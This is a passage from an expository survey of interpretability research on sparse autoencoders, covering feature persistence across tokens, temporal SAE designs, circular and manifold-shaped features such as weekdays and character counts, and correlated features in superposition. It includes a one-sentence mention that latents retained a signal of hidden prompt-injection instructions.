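Lubana and colleagues argue that ordinary SAEs are a poor match for such data because they assume that features are independent over time. The argument extends Olshausen and Field's interpretation of a sparsity penalty as a prior, a distribution assumed before seeing the data. For a text of $T$ tokens, an SAE with decoder $D$ and latents $z_t$ minimises

$$L=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert x_t-Dz_t\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_{t=1}^{T}R(z_t)$$

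where $R$ is the sparsity penalty. Minimising $L$ is the same as maximising

$$e^{-L}=\prod_{t=1}^{T}e^{-\lVert x_t-Dz_t\rVert^2}\;\prod_{t=1}^{T}e^{-\lambda R(z_t)}$$

If the reconstruction errors are Gaussian, the left-hand product is, up to constants, the probability of the activations given the latents. The right-hand product is the prior on the latents. It has a separate factor for each token, so latents on different tokens are independent under the prior. The factors all have the same form, so the number of active latents also has the same distribution, and hence the same expected value, at every position.

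How strictly an SAE limits the number of active latents depends on its type. A TopK SAE uses exactly $k$ active latents on every token. A BatchTopK SAE keeps the largest values across a batch of tokens, so it fixes only the average and can use more latents on some tokens than others. For a JumpReLU SAE, training only penalizes each active latent. With BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs, L0 can therefore grow over a text if the extra latents improve the reconstruction enough.

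The prior doesn't prevent an SAE from learning persistent latents. Under an L0 penalty, a latent that fires on 50 consecutive tokens adds $50\lambda$ to the loss, the same as one that fires on 50 scattered tokens, so the penalty neither favours nor discourages persistence. Researchers also usually train SAEs on shuffled tokens, and the encoder processes each token separately, so the two features with 5% density look identical during training. If the activations contain the document-level feature on every token, a latent can detect it on every token.

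An ordinary SAE can't combine weak evidence from neighbouring tokens, so it may miss features that are weak on each token but last a long time. Suppose a persistent feature has strength 0.3 and interference has a standard deviation of 0.15. On a single token, the feature is only two standard deviations above the noise. Averaged over 25 tokens, it would be ten standard deviations above the noise if the interference were independent between tokens.

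Lubana and colleagues also prove that latents can become unstable when only a few can be active at once. As long as the same $K$ latents are active, the reconstruction can vary in at most $K$ dimensions. If the activations vary locally in more than $K$ dimensions, an accurate SAE has to switch to different latents for nearby points. A topic that changes smoothly could then appear as a series of unrelated latents. This is a good explanation of how SAEs could lose context, but the growth in intrinsic dimension doesn't show that they do, because the proof concerns variation close to a single point and the measurement compares activations from different texts.

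### How long do ordinary latents last?

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether the latents of ordinary SAEs persist in Gemma 2 2B and a smaller open model, Pythia-160M. They used two kinds of SAE that don't model time, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. A Matryoshka SAE trains a small dictionary inside a larger one so that the small one learns more general latents.

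For each latent $j$, they projected the activations onto its decoder direction to get a reading $p_j$. They then calculated how much of the rise in this reading remained $\tau$ tokens after the latent had fired:

$$R_j(\tau)=\frac{E[p_j^{(t+\tau)}\mid j\text{ active at }t]-E[p_j]}{E[p_j^{(t)}\mid j\text{ active at }t]-E[p_j]}$$

If the reading contained only the feature itself, $R_j$ would be 0 at every lag for the random feature with 5% density and close to 1 within a document for the document-level feature.

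The control text joined intact sentences from different documents, so it had no common subject. In natural text, median persistence fell roughly as $\tau^{-0.32}$, where $\tau$ is the lag in tokens, and stayed clearly above zero after 512 tokens. In the control, the exponent was between $-0.87$ and $-0.92$, and persistence soon reached approximately zero. Under these fits, persistence at a lag of 100 is 23% of its value at a lag of 1 in natural text, and less than 2% in the control. Most of the long-range persistence therefore comes from the continuity of the document.

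This shows that activations stay aligned with a latent's direction, which can happen without the latent continuing to fire, because related features that overlap with the direction can also keep the reading high. For example, a latent for one medical term may have a raised reading throughout a medical article even if the term appears only twice.

Luo and colleagues then tested whether ordinary SAEs miss information that earlier latents could supply. They added the latents from an earlier token to the reconstruction, with one learned weight per latent. In Pythia, latents from the previous token removed 0.89% of the BatchTopK SAE's remaining error and 0.61% of the Matryoshka SAE's. In Gemma, they removed about 0.4%, while latents from 16 tokens back removed about 0.02%. Latents from unrelated text gave no improvement.

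So the effect depends on real context, but it is tiny. The Gemma SAE left about 27% of the variance unexplained, so the correction recovered only about 0.1% of the total variance. The test is narrow because it uses one lag at a time and lets each latent contribute only along its own direction. Still, we would expect a larger improvement if ordinary SAEs missed much persistent information along their latents' directions.

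A simple baseline in the same paper gives more direct evidence that ordinary latents contain context. Luo and colleagues joined exam questions from different subjects and trained a linear probe to identify the subject at each token. The probe's AUC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) was 0.79 with all the latents of a BatchTopK SAE, and rose to 0.91 when they replaced each latent with a running average of its recent values. The SAE had therefore learned latents that identify the subject, although the information was spread over many tokens. This supports the view that the independence prior doesn't favour persistence but still allows it.

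### Building time into the dictionary

Lubana and colleagues propose an alternative called Temporal Feature Analysis, which divides each activation into two parts:

$$x_t=D z_{p,t}+D z_{n,t}$$

An attention layer builds the predictable code $z_{p,t}$ from earlier activations. The method subtracts the predictable part and encodes the remainder with an ordinary TopK or BatchTopK step, which gives the novel code $z_{n,t}$. Only the novel code has to be sparse. Lubana and colleagues still assume that novel information is independent over time, but they acknowledge that this may be wrong.

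In tests on Gemma 2 2B, the method reconstructed activations about as well as a BatchTopK SAE. The predictable part made up 74% to 81% of the reconstruction by vector length. On its own, however, it explained only 11% to 17% of the variance, compared with 64% to 66% for the novel part. This suggests that much of the predictable part is an average that hardly changes.

Changes in the predictable codes follow the text's structure. In 50 short stories written by GPT-5, these codes were much more similar for tokens from the same event than for tokens from different events. Ordinary SAEs generally gave two tokens dissimilar codes even when both tokens came from the same event.

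The predictable code uses a couple of thousand dictionary entries, so it is extremely dense by L0. But within one text it varies in only about 20 to 30 dimensions, compared with about 400 for the novel code. Lubana and colleagues describe this as another form of sparsity, but it could equally reflect slow change. If the same 300 features stayed on at constant strength throughout a text, the code would be the same vector on every token and occupy one dimension. We can therefore infer little from a low dimension about how many context features are active.

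A Temporal SAE makes a smaller change to the standard design. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, reserved 20% of the latents for high-level information and trained these to reconstruct the activations as well as they could without the rest. For a batch of $N$ pairs of adjacent tokens, with high-level codes $z_t^{(i)}$ and $z_{t-1}^{(i)}$, they added the loss

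$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp s(z_t^{(i)},z_{t-1}^{(i)})}{\sum_j\exp s(z_t^{(i)},z_{t-1}^{(j)})}$$

and a matching term with the roles of the two tokens exchanged. Here $s$ is cosine similarity. The loss is low when adjacent tokens have more similar codes than tokens from different pairs, so making every high-level latent constant would not reduce it.

The high-level latents changed more smoothly from token to token and better predicted the subject of an exam question and which question a token came from. The result depends on which tokens the loss compares. When Bhalla and colleagues had the loss compare each token with a random one from the previous 25 or so, accuracy at identifying the question rose by 11 percentage points, but accuracy at identifying parts of speech fell by 10. So longer-lasting latents can mean less information about the current word.

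Bhalla and colleagues also noticed that, when two unrelated passages were joined, some latents kept firing after the first passage ended. The encoder has no memory, so whatever these latents detected was present in the later activations. The language model may have been carrying over information from the first passage, as Bhalla and colleagues suggest, but some of these latents may have been too broad to distinguish the two passages.

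In a Persistent SAE, Luo and colleagues instead let each latent learn its own timescale. The encoder produces a sparse activation $a_j$ for each token, and the decoder reads a running average of it:

$$h_j^{(t)}=\lambda_j h_j^{(t-1)}+(1-\lambda_j)a_j^{(t)}$$

Here $\lambda_j$ is a learned persistence coefficient, unrelated to the penalty weight $\lambda$. A latent with $\lambda_j$ near 0 follows the current token, and one with $\lambda_j$ near 1 changes slowly.

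Most of the learned timescales were very short. In Pythia-160M, the median coefficient was about 0.13, and 95% of latents were below about 0.45. At 0.45, less than 2% of a latent's value remains after five tokens without new activity. Larger models tended to have higher coefficients, but even in Pythia-12B the median was only 0.34.

Features may last longer than these figures suggest, because the encoder can detect a persistent feature again in the current activation without carrying it over from earlier tokens. For example, Luo and colleagues tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent reads. The slowest 1% of latents in Gemma retained some signal of the hidden instructions up to 350 tokens later. At a coefficient of 0.92, almost nothing would remain after 350 tokens. Unless the signal came from the few latents with coefficients close to 1, the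 same latents must have fired again, as Luo and colleagues also suggest.

They compared all these methods on Gemma 2 2B, using the same amount of training data for each.

| Method | Variance explained | Using only the 20 largest entries | Nonzero entries per token | Interpretability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK SAE | 73% | 72% | 20 | 0.87 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 71% | 69% | 20 | 0.89 |
| Temporal SAE | 70% | 68% | 20 | 0.85 |
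| Persistent SAE | 73% | 69% | 560 | 0.85 |
| Temporal Feature Analysis | 62% | 29% | 3,678 | 0.78 |

As before, the interpretability score comes from testing a language model's explanations of the latents. For Temporal Feature Analysis, the score covers only the novel code, and for the Persistent SAE, it covers the activations before averaging.

None of the temporal methods improves on the ordinary SAEs in reconstruction or average interpretability, but they make context easier to access. The slowest 1% of the Persistent SAE's latents identified the subject with an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.52 for a random 1% of BatchTopK latents. But these slow latents had an interpretability score of 0.79, compared with 0.89 for the fastest half. They are smooth mainly because of the averaging, since their activations before averaging fluctuated more than those of ordinary SAEs.

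The other papers report smaller drawbacks for their own methods. Bhalla and colleagues found that Temporal SAEs explained at most one percentage point less variance than ordinary SAEs. They were equally interpretable on Gemma and slightly less interpretable on Pythia. Lubana and colleagues found no meaningful loss of reconstruction quality with Temporal Feature Analysis, but they trained it on twice as many tokens as Luo and colleagues did, so the low figure in the table may be partly due to too little training.

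### Few new features or few in total?

The assumption that features are independent from one token to the next clearly fails, and the shuffled-text control is the best evidence. Features can still be sparse, since a document-level feature can be off in 95% of documents.

Each token plausibly adds only a few new features while older ones remain active, but the success of Temporal Feature Analysis is weak evidence for this. The method requires the novel code to be sparse and allows the predictable code to be dense, so the contrast between them is largely built in. An ordinary SAE with about 20 active latents explains just as much variance. If hundreds of strong context features were active on a typical token, so few latents should explain much less. Many weak ones could still be in the 27% of the variance that the Gemma SAEs leave unexplained.

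The evidence therefore doesn't settle whether the total number of active features stays small late in a passage, which depends on the disputed true L0. A more direct test than intrinsic dimension would be to fix the number of active latents and measure how reconstruction error changes with position. The error should rise through the text if strong context features accumulate, but level off if old features switch off as fast as new ones appear. The texts would need to be long, because persistence was still measurable at 512 tokens, the longest lag Luo and colleagues tested.

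## Are features switched on and off, or do they vary continuously?

Density and persistence describe when a feature is active, but not which values it takes while active or whether it has an inactive state. There are four main cases.

| Kind of feature | Values | Example | In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 0 or 1 | Whether a token is the word "cat" | A special case of graded features |
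| Graded | 0 or a positive strength | How strongly a text points to Monday | The standard case |
| Signed | Positive or negative, almost never 0 | The coordinate behind an antipodal pair of latents | No. One variant has negative values, but its features are still usually exactly zero |
| Multidimensional | A point in a plane or a larger space | A day's position on a circle of weekdays | Only discussed in an appendix |

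A multidimensional feature can still be sparse. A day-of-the-week feature, for example, is inactive on most tokens. A signed quantity with no inactive state is harder to reconcile with the toy models, because superposition in those models depends on features being inactive most of the time.

### Circles of days and months

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) defined what it means for a feature to need several dimensions. They call a feature reducible if perpendicular axes can split it into parts that vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or into parts that never occur together, such as dog breeds with one axis each. A circle can't be split either way. Knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other, whichever way the axes point.

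Real activations rarely fit such definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues score how closely each feature fits them. One score is the smallest mutual information between the feature's parts over all rotations. The other is the largest share of points close to a single line (or flat surface, in more dimensions). Strictly, seven fixed points on a circle would be reducible, since a line can pass through two of them and miss the rest. Whether the days of the week form one feature or seven therefore depends partly on whether any activations fall between those points.

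To find candidates, Engels and colleagues grouped SAE latents with similar decoder directions and reconstructed the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century each formed a circle in the correct order. These groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 by the combined scores. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component measured intensity, which set the circle's radius, so the full shape was closer to a cone.

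Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 143 of the 144 month questions correctly and Mistral 7B answered 125, though both did worse on weekdays. For each prompt, the researchers moved the activations to a different day's or month's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation vector. GPT-2 has the circles too, but answered only 10 of the month questions correctly, about as many as expected from guessing.

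This shows that the plane encodes the day or month and that later layers use it, but not that the model finds the answer by moving around the circle.

### Numbers in addition

Llama 3.1 8B seems to use a different method. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how it answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. The two inputs come together at layer 18, but a circle of answer months appears at the final token only around layers 22 to 25.

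The sum itself has several circular components. Earlier work on ordinary addition had found that models represent a number $n$ by pairs of coordinates

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi n}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n}{T}\right)$$

with periods $T$ of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. With a period of 10, the position gives the last digit, so 4 and 14 coincide. With a period of 2, the sine is always zero and the cosine is 1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones, which makes parity a signed feature with two values and no inactive state.

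Feucht and colleagues found the same components in questions about months, weekdays and hours. When they copied the relevant part of the activations from "six months after August" into an unrelated addition problem, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. The periods could explain the 114, since all six divide 100 and these coordinates are therefore identical for 14 and 114.

They also trained probes for the coordinates on ordinary addition and used those probes to change the answers to calendar questions. This worked only after they enlarged the coordinates to ten times their usual size, so other parts of the activations probably carry the sum as well. At layer 18, 28 neurons (about 0.2% of the layer) perform the addition in all four tasks, with separate clusters for different periods.

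This is good evidence that some features need several dimensions, but weaker evidence that they vary continuously, because the sums are all whole numbers and each circle has only as many positions as its period.

### A curve that counts characters

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) examines a quantity with many more values, the number of characters in the current line of text. A model needs this count to predict line breaks when text has a fixed line width. Gurnee and colleagues wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks it.

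A linear probe predicted the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, but the model does not seem to store the count along a single direction. The average activations for each of the 150 counts formed a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to capture 95% of the curve's variance. Such a curve is a simple feature manifold, a smooth shape on which position represents a value.

Removing the six-dimensional subspace increased the model's error mainly where the next token was a line break. In a prompt that ended 42 characters into a line, Gurnee and colleagues also replaced the part of the activations that represents the character count with its average for another count. This changed whether the model predicted a line break, as expected if the model uses the curve.

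The extra dimensions help the model tell nearby counts apart. If 150 counts lay along one direction, neighbouring counts would be almost indistinguishable unless the largest values were enormous. A curve can separate them while keeping all the vectors about the same length. The curve also makes it easier to compare the count with the line width. One attention head rotates the curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, so the match is strong just before the line is full. With a single direction, the head could only multiply the count by the width, and the product would keep growing without marking the end of the line.

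A sparse dictionary describes the same curve with ten features. Each is active over its own range of counts, such as 35 to 55 characters, and usually two are active at once. If all counts were equally common, each feature would be active on about 20% of tokens, even though every token has a character count. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* reports similar hill-shaped responses in SAEs for open models, and that automatic labels for these latents often miss their role in counting.

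### Presence-coding and value-coding

Features that only detect whether something is present can also form a recognisable shape. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* therefore distinguishes two kinds of representation. In presence-coding, a linear classifier can read off a yes-or-no property, such as whether a token is the word "cat". In value-coding, a linear probe can read off a real number, such as a coordinate or the sine of an angle.

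The paper's example of value-coding is a small network trained on the 1,000 most populous US cities to give the compass direction of one city from another (Seattle is north-west of Denver). The training data never stated the coordinates, and each pair of cities appeared only once, so co-occurrence could not have produced a map. A linear probe still recovered the coordinates of held-out cities with an $R^2$ of 0.98. Keeping only the coordinate directions reduced the network's accuracy from 97.9% to 93.2%, while removing only those directions reduced it to 22.4%.

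Sparsity means little for a coordinate of this kind. A city at longitude zero still has a longitude, and moving the origin of the map would change which cities have the value zero.

Both definitions can apply to the same activations. If the seven weekdays sit at the corners of a heptagon, a linear classifier can pick out Monday, and a linear probe can read the sine and cosine of each day's angle. The paper suggests checking whether the shape matches how the features occur together in the data. The two match for months, which favours presence-coding, whereas the city map must come from the task rather than from co-occurrence.

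### How tiling makes a circle look sparse

An SAE can't represent a circle as a single object because it can only combine directions with non-negative strengths. If the sparsity penalty is strong enough, the best solution may be to use many latents, each covering a short arc of the circle.

Suppose that the variable is a point on a circle of radius 1, and that $n$ latents point in evenly spaced directions, with only the nearest one firing. If the point is at an angle $\varphi$ from that latent, the best reconstruction has length $\cos\varphi$ and a squared error of $\sin^2\varphi$. The error is largest halfway between two latents, where $\varphi=\pi/n$. The worst and average squared errors are

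$$\sin^2\frac{\pi}{n} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac12\left(1-\frac{\sin(2\pi/n)}{2\pi/n}\right)$$

The table assumes that the variable has a value on every token and that all angles are equally common.

| Latents | Density of each | Worst squared error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 50% | 18% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 15% | 5.0% |
| 16 | 6.3% | 3.8% | 1.3% |
| 32 | 3.1% | 1.0% | 0.3% |

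Four latents, arranged as two antipodal pairs with one pair for each axis, would reconstruct the circle perfectly, but two of them would be active on almost every token. If each active latent adds $\lambda$ to the loss, the two pairs have a loss of $2\lambda$, while 32 tiles have a loss of $\lambda$ plus an average error of 0.003. The tiles therefore have a lower loss whenever $\lambda$ is above 0.003.

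With 32 tiles, the dictionary splits the model's single two-dimensional variable into 32 rare, mutually exclusive latents. None of them counts as dense, although the variable is always present. There are also sixteen latents for each dimension of the plane, which looks like superposition even though a single variable fills the plane. A dictionary with more latents than dimensions is therefore not enough to show that a model uses superposition.

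The L0 is less misleading here because a point on the circle always has length 1, so it interferes with a feature in a random direction about as much as one ordinary active feature of strength 1. Counting one active latent per token therefore gives the right amount of interference, even though the number of features and their densities are wrong.

### Could tiling use up the dictionary?

Michaud and colleagues, whose simulation left most of a large dictionary covering one common feature, worked out when this should happen. They treat SAE training as a division of $N$ latents among features. Feature $i$ has density $p_i$ and receives $n_i$ latents, and the total loss is

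$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i), \qquad p_i\propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}, \qquad L_i(n_i)=n_i^{-\beta}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ sets how quickly features become rarer, and $\beta$ sets how quickly extra latents reduce the error on one feature. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features the SAE covers grows in proportion to the number of latents $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, it grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. For example, with $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.25$, ten times as many latents would cover 6.8 times as many features.

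By this reasoning, simple circles and curves should be fairly harmless. The average error in the tiling example falls roughly as $1/n^2$, so $\beta$ is 2. On a $D$-dimensional manifold, halving the spacing between latents takes $2^D$ times as many of them, so $\beta=2/D$. With $\alpha=0.5$, the value in Michaud and colleagues' simulation, $D$ would have to exceed 4 before tiling took over. The Zipf-like slopes of −1.0 to −1.2 reported for SAE latents imply an $\alpha$ of at most 0.2, so $D$ would have to exceed 10. However, those slopes describe latents, whose densities tiling may already have changed. Michaud and colleagues say they don't know either exponent for real models.

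SAEs may also stop tiling early because features vary in strength. In tests by Michaud and colleagues on artificial data, dozens of latents could divide up a circle of fixed radius before the loss levelled off, but this tiling disappeared once the points also varied in strength. The cone-like shapes that Engels and colleagues found suggest that real features vary in strength too.

### Can sparse directions make up the curve?

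Tiling shows that a continuous variable can look like a set of sparse features, but separate features can also be mistaken for a continuous variable. In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, five independent sparse features form a regular pentagon in a plane, even though they are not values of one circular variable. Likewise, a smooth curve drawn through the average activations for the seven days of the week may pass through regions where the model's activations never fall.

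If the variable is continuous, some natural inputs should produce activations between the known points, and moving an activation there should have an intermediate effect. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral 7B, where "very early on Monday" moved the activations towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moved them towards Tuesday.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this more thoroughly, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. They reproduced the shifts, but those for explicit clock times were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving an activation halfway to the next or previous day changed the model's predicted time of day by about one minute at most. Moving it the same distance along a direction outside the circle's plane changed the prediction by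 one to two hours. So the model represents the time of day mostly outside that plane.

When a sentence left the day uncertain, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activations stayed near one day's direction, so they didn't fill the gaps between days either. They moved towards the centre as the uncertainty increased. When both days were equally likely, their distance from the centre was 21% to 27% smaller than when one day was certain.

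Natural text gave a similar result. Gupta and colleagues took web excerpts that ended in a weekday and swapped in each of the other six days. Activations for the same day were widely scattered, mostly because each excerpt's preceding text shifted the activations for all seven days in the same way. After they subtracted that shift, seven separate clusters remained.

Moving activations evenly around the circle at layer 2 changed the model's output in steps, with little change near each weekday and rapid change between weekdays. The same movement at layer 28 had a much smoother effect, perhaps because little computation remains to sharpen it. A smooth response to steering at a late layer is therefore weak evidence that a variable is continuous.

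The staircase also has two weaknesses as evidence. The scores for weekday names as the next token account for much but not all of it, and researchers don't fully understand why some regions of activation space are less sensitive to changes than others. The results on time of day and natural text don't depend on either issue, and they favour seven separate states.

These results fit the standard toy model quite well. Each weekday has its own direction and a graded strength, and the days are nearly mutually exclusive, so they can share a plane with little interference. The calendar order needs a further explanation, such as how often different days occur together.

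Weekdays are an easy case for this account because there are only seven of them. The character count is better evidence for a continuous variable, because neighbouring counts blend together, with a typical probe error of about five characters, and the attention head acts on the whole curve at once. But Gurnee and colleagues found the same ten features in dictionaries of different sizes, which is more regular than we would expect from arbitrary tiles. They regard the features and the curve as two valid descriptions of the same representation. In either description, the count is never inactive in text with fixed line widths.

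### Looking for manifolds directly

If an SAE breaks a manifold into pieces, it may be possible to put them back together. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three outcomes. An SAE captures a manifold if a small, fixed group of latents spans it. It shatters the manifold if each latent covers a separate region, as in the tiling example, and dilutes it if many redundant latents overlap.

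They trained five kinds of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B and measured how many latents each needed to reconstruct known manifolds, such as colours, temperatures and years. Reconstruction kept improving as they used many more latents than each manifold has dimensions, so dilution was the usual outcome. In the manifold for years, some latents fired on years with a particular last digit, while others indicated the decade. Because diluted latents overlap, one variable can add several latents to the L0, unlike in the example where only one tile is active at a time.

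To regroup the latents, Bhalla and colleagues recorded only whether each was on ($s_i=1$) or off ($s_i=-1$), and fitted the model

$$p(s)\propto\exp\Bigl(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}\,s_i s_j+\sum_i h_i\,s_i\Bigr)$$

The term $h_i$ accounts for how often a latent fires overall, and $J_{ij}$ measures how strongly two latents are linked after controlling for the others. Links are positive between latents that jointly span a manifold and negative between tiles that exclude one another. In a small comparison with three latents for each of three manifolds, these links separated the groups clearly, but similarity between decoder directions did not. The clustering method of Engels and colleagues may therefore have missed many multidimensional features.

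The procedure recovered the manifolds for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for measurement uncertainty in scientific text. But negative links can't prove that a group forms a continuous manifold, because unordered alternatives such as dog breeds also exclude one another. Bhalla and colleagues call the regrouping a workaround, since latents that respond to several things make the links less clear.

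*Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (Dooms and Gauderis, 2025) instead changes the latents themselves, using the form $(l\cdot x)(r\cdot x)$, which multiplies two linear readings of the activation vector $x$. Sums of these latents can describe curved shapes. For example, if $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular unit vectors, $(u\cdot x)^2+(v\cdot x)^2$ has the same value everywhere on a circle in their plane, so it can detect a circular variable whatever its angle. The paper presents the method as an initial step and shows four example subspaces. One arranges meanings of "new" in a triangle, another arranges the first digits of years in a circle, and the other two look like ordinary linear features.

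## Do features occur independently of one another?

Two features with densities $p_i$ and $p_j$ are independent if the fraction of tokens on which both are active, $p_{ij}$, equals $p_i\,p_j$. The correlation, also called the phi coefficient when both variables are yes or no, measures the departure from this:

$$\phi_{ij}=\frac{p_{ij}-p_i\,p_j}{\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)\,p_j(1-p_j)}}$$

Two features with 5% density are active together on 0.25% of tokens if they are independent. If their correlation is 0.5, they are active together on 2.6% of tokens, and when one is active the other has a 52.5% chance of being active too. Negative correlations between rare features are always small. If two features with 5% density never occur together, their correlation is only −0.053.

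In the standard toy models, every pair of features has zero correlation. But in images, nearby filters respond together, and in text, features persist from one token to the next. Correlations between different features on the same token matter most for superposition, because those are the features that interfere.

In the earlier example with two features in one dimension, the expected error is twice the probability that both are active. If each feature is active 5% of the time, this error is 0.005 when the features are independent, compared with 0.05 for dropping one of them. If their correlation is 0.5, the error is 0.053, so sharing the dimension in this way is slightly worse than dropping one feature.

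Even tiny correlations matter if they are widespread. In the earlier example of 10,000 features with 1% density, the number active at once averages 100. Its standard deviation is 10 if the features are independent, but 100 if every pair has a correlation of 0.01. Some inputs would then have hardly any active features and others several hundred.

### Latents that fire in the same documents

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) measured which SAE latents fire together in Gemma 2 2B. They ran 50,000 documents from the Pile through the model and a layer 12 SAE with about 16,000 latents and an average L0 of 41. They counted two latents as co-occurring if both activated above 1 somewhere in the same 256-token block. They then grouped the latents by the phi coefficients between them, without using the latents' directions.

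When the latents were divided into two groups, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three groups, the prose group split into one for dialogue and short messages and another for scientific papers. Latents in the same group also tended to have similar decoder directions. The agreement between these groups and groups based on direction alone was 954 standard deviations above chance. A classifier could predict a latent's group from its direction with an accuracy 74 standard deviations above that for random directions. With so many latents, these figures rule out chance but don't measure how strong the relationship is.

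Using 256-token blocks has a large effect on the correlations. Suppose that a tenth of all text is code, and that two latents each fire on 1% of code tokens, independently of one another within code, and never on anything else. Each will appear in 92% of code blocks, so their correlation across blocks is 0.92, compared with only 0.009 across tokens. The groups found by Li and colleagues are therefore good evidence that features depend on the type of document, but the block-level correlations can't be used to estimate interference. Even in this example, the two latents fire on the same token ten times as often as they would if they were independent across all text. Many pairs share a document type, so the small token-level correlations could still add up.

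### Dependence that ICA leaves behind

Word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector learned from the words around it, show a similar kind of dependence. Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings*, applied ICA to 300-dimensional embeddings. Many of the resulting components have a recognisable meaning, such as food or biology. As with images, the components are uncorrelated but not fully independent. To measure the remaining dependence, Oyama and colleagues scaled each component $S_i$ to mean 0 and variance 1 and calculated

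$$E(S_i^2S_j^2)=1+\mathrm{cov}(S_i^2,S_j^2)$$

This equals 1 if the components are independent. It was 1.93 for the components whose top words were "dishes" and "beer", and 0.99 for the "dishes" component and one for statesmen and astronomers. The most dependent pairs shared many words. For example, "ribose" had large values on a component for DNA and proteins and on one for acids and other chemicals.

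Oyama and colleagues also asked GPT-4o mini which of two components was closer in meaning to a third. It chose the component most dependent on the third 69% of the time and a randomly chosen, weakly dependent one 27% of the time. When the fifth most dependent component replaced the most dependent one, the figures were 56.5% and 40.5%.

These results suggest that related meanings are not independent, but the formula averages over the vocabulary and counts every word once, so it measures how often a single word combines two meanings. It doesn't capture features that occur together in text because different words in the same passage carry them.

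### Ten thousand words in a narrow vector

Neither study can show what correlation does to superposition, because the underlying features are unknown. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* avoids this problem by using words as the features. Its text is WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with about 103 million words. After removing very common words such as prepositions, it keeps the 10,000 most frequent as its vocabulary. Each sample covers 20 consecutive records, where a record is a line or paragraph. The sample is a list of 10,000 zeros and ones, with a 1 for each vocabulary word that appears in those records.

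The training set had 1,621,198 samples and the validation set had 180,133. The corpus is too small for that many separate windows of text, so the samples must overlap heavily. If the researchers split them at random, most validation samples share nearly all their text with some training sample, and the validation scores are less independent than they look.

The network is the same tied-weight autoencoder as in Elhage and colleagues' toy model, and it compresses each sample $f$ into $m$ numbers. Only the data differ. The words have realistic frequencies and correlations, and the researchers know exactly which features are present in every sample.

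### When interference helps

Before the ReLU, the reconstruction of feature $i$ is

$$\hat f_i=\lVert w_i\rVert^2f_i+\underbrace{\sum_{j\neq i}(w_i\cdot w_j)\,f_j}_{\text{interference }\mathcal I_i}+b_i$$

Interference from other active features can only add error to the estimate of $f_i$ if the features are independent, but if they are correlated, the other features are evidence about $f_i$ and their interference can contribute part of its correct value.

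In the two-feature example, the network can store both features in the same direction, instead of opposite directions, and output their average for each. Both outputs are correct when the features are both active or both inactive. When only one is active, both outputs are 0.5 and the total squared error is 0.5. At 5% density, the expected errors are as follows.

| Scheme | Independent features | Correlation of 0.5 |
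|---|---|---|
| Opposite directions with a ReLU | 0.005 | 0.053 |
| Same direction, each output the average | 0.048 | 0.024 |
| One feature stored, zero guessed for the other | 0.050 | 0.050 |

The shared direction has a lower error than opposite directions once the correlation exceeds about 0.30. It lowers the error by discarding some of the distinction between the two features.

The same reasoning applies to many features if we first leave out the ReLU. Let $f_i$ now stand for the feature's deviation from its mean, with the bias accounting for the means. The best possible $P=W^{\top}W$ projects the data onto the $m$ directions of greatest variance, as PCA does. Writing $\varepsilon_i=f_i-\hat f_i$ for the reconstruction error and rearranging gives

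$$\mathcal I_i=(1-P_{ii})\,f_i-\varepsilon_i$$

If the features vary together so closely that their covariance matrix has a rank of at most $m$, the projection loses nothing and every $\varepsilon_i$ is zero. The interference is then proportional to the feature itself and supplies exactly what is missing from the feature's own reading. Real covariance matrices are only nearly low-rank, with most of the variance in a few directions. The total expected squared error is then $\sum_{k>m}\lambda_k$, the variance in the directions that the projection discards. The interference helps more when this error is smaller.

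This arrangement can be combined with a ReLU. Correlated words raise each other's reconstructions, and a negative bias removes the weak false positives that appear when a word is absent but words correlated with it are present.

### Narrow bottlenecks and weight decay

A network's width can affect which of the two strategies it uses. The researchers tested this with 12 synthetic features whose correlations followed a circle, like those of the months of the year. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU network arranged the features in a circle, as a network without a ReLU did. With six to ten dimensions, it used opposite pairs instead. Six is the fewest dimensions that can hold 12 features in separate opposite pairs. With 12 dimensions, each feature had its own direction and the circle disappeared.

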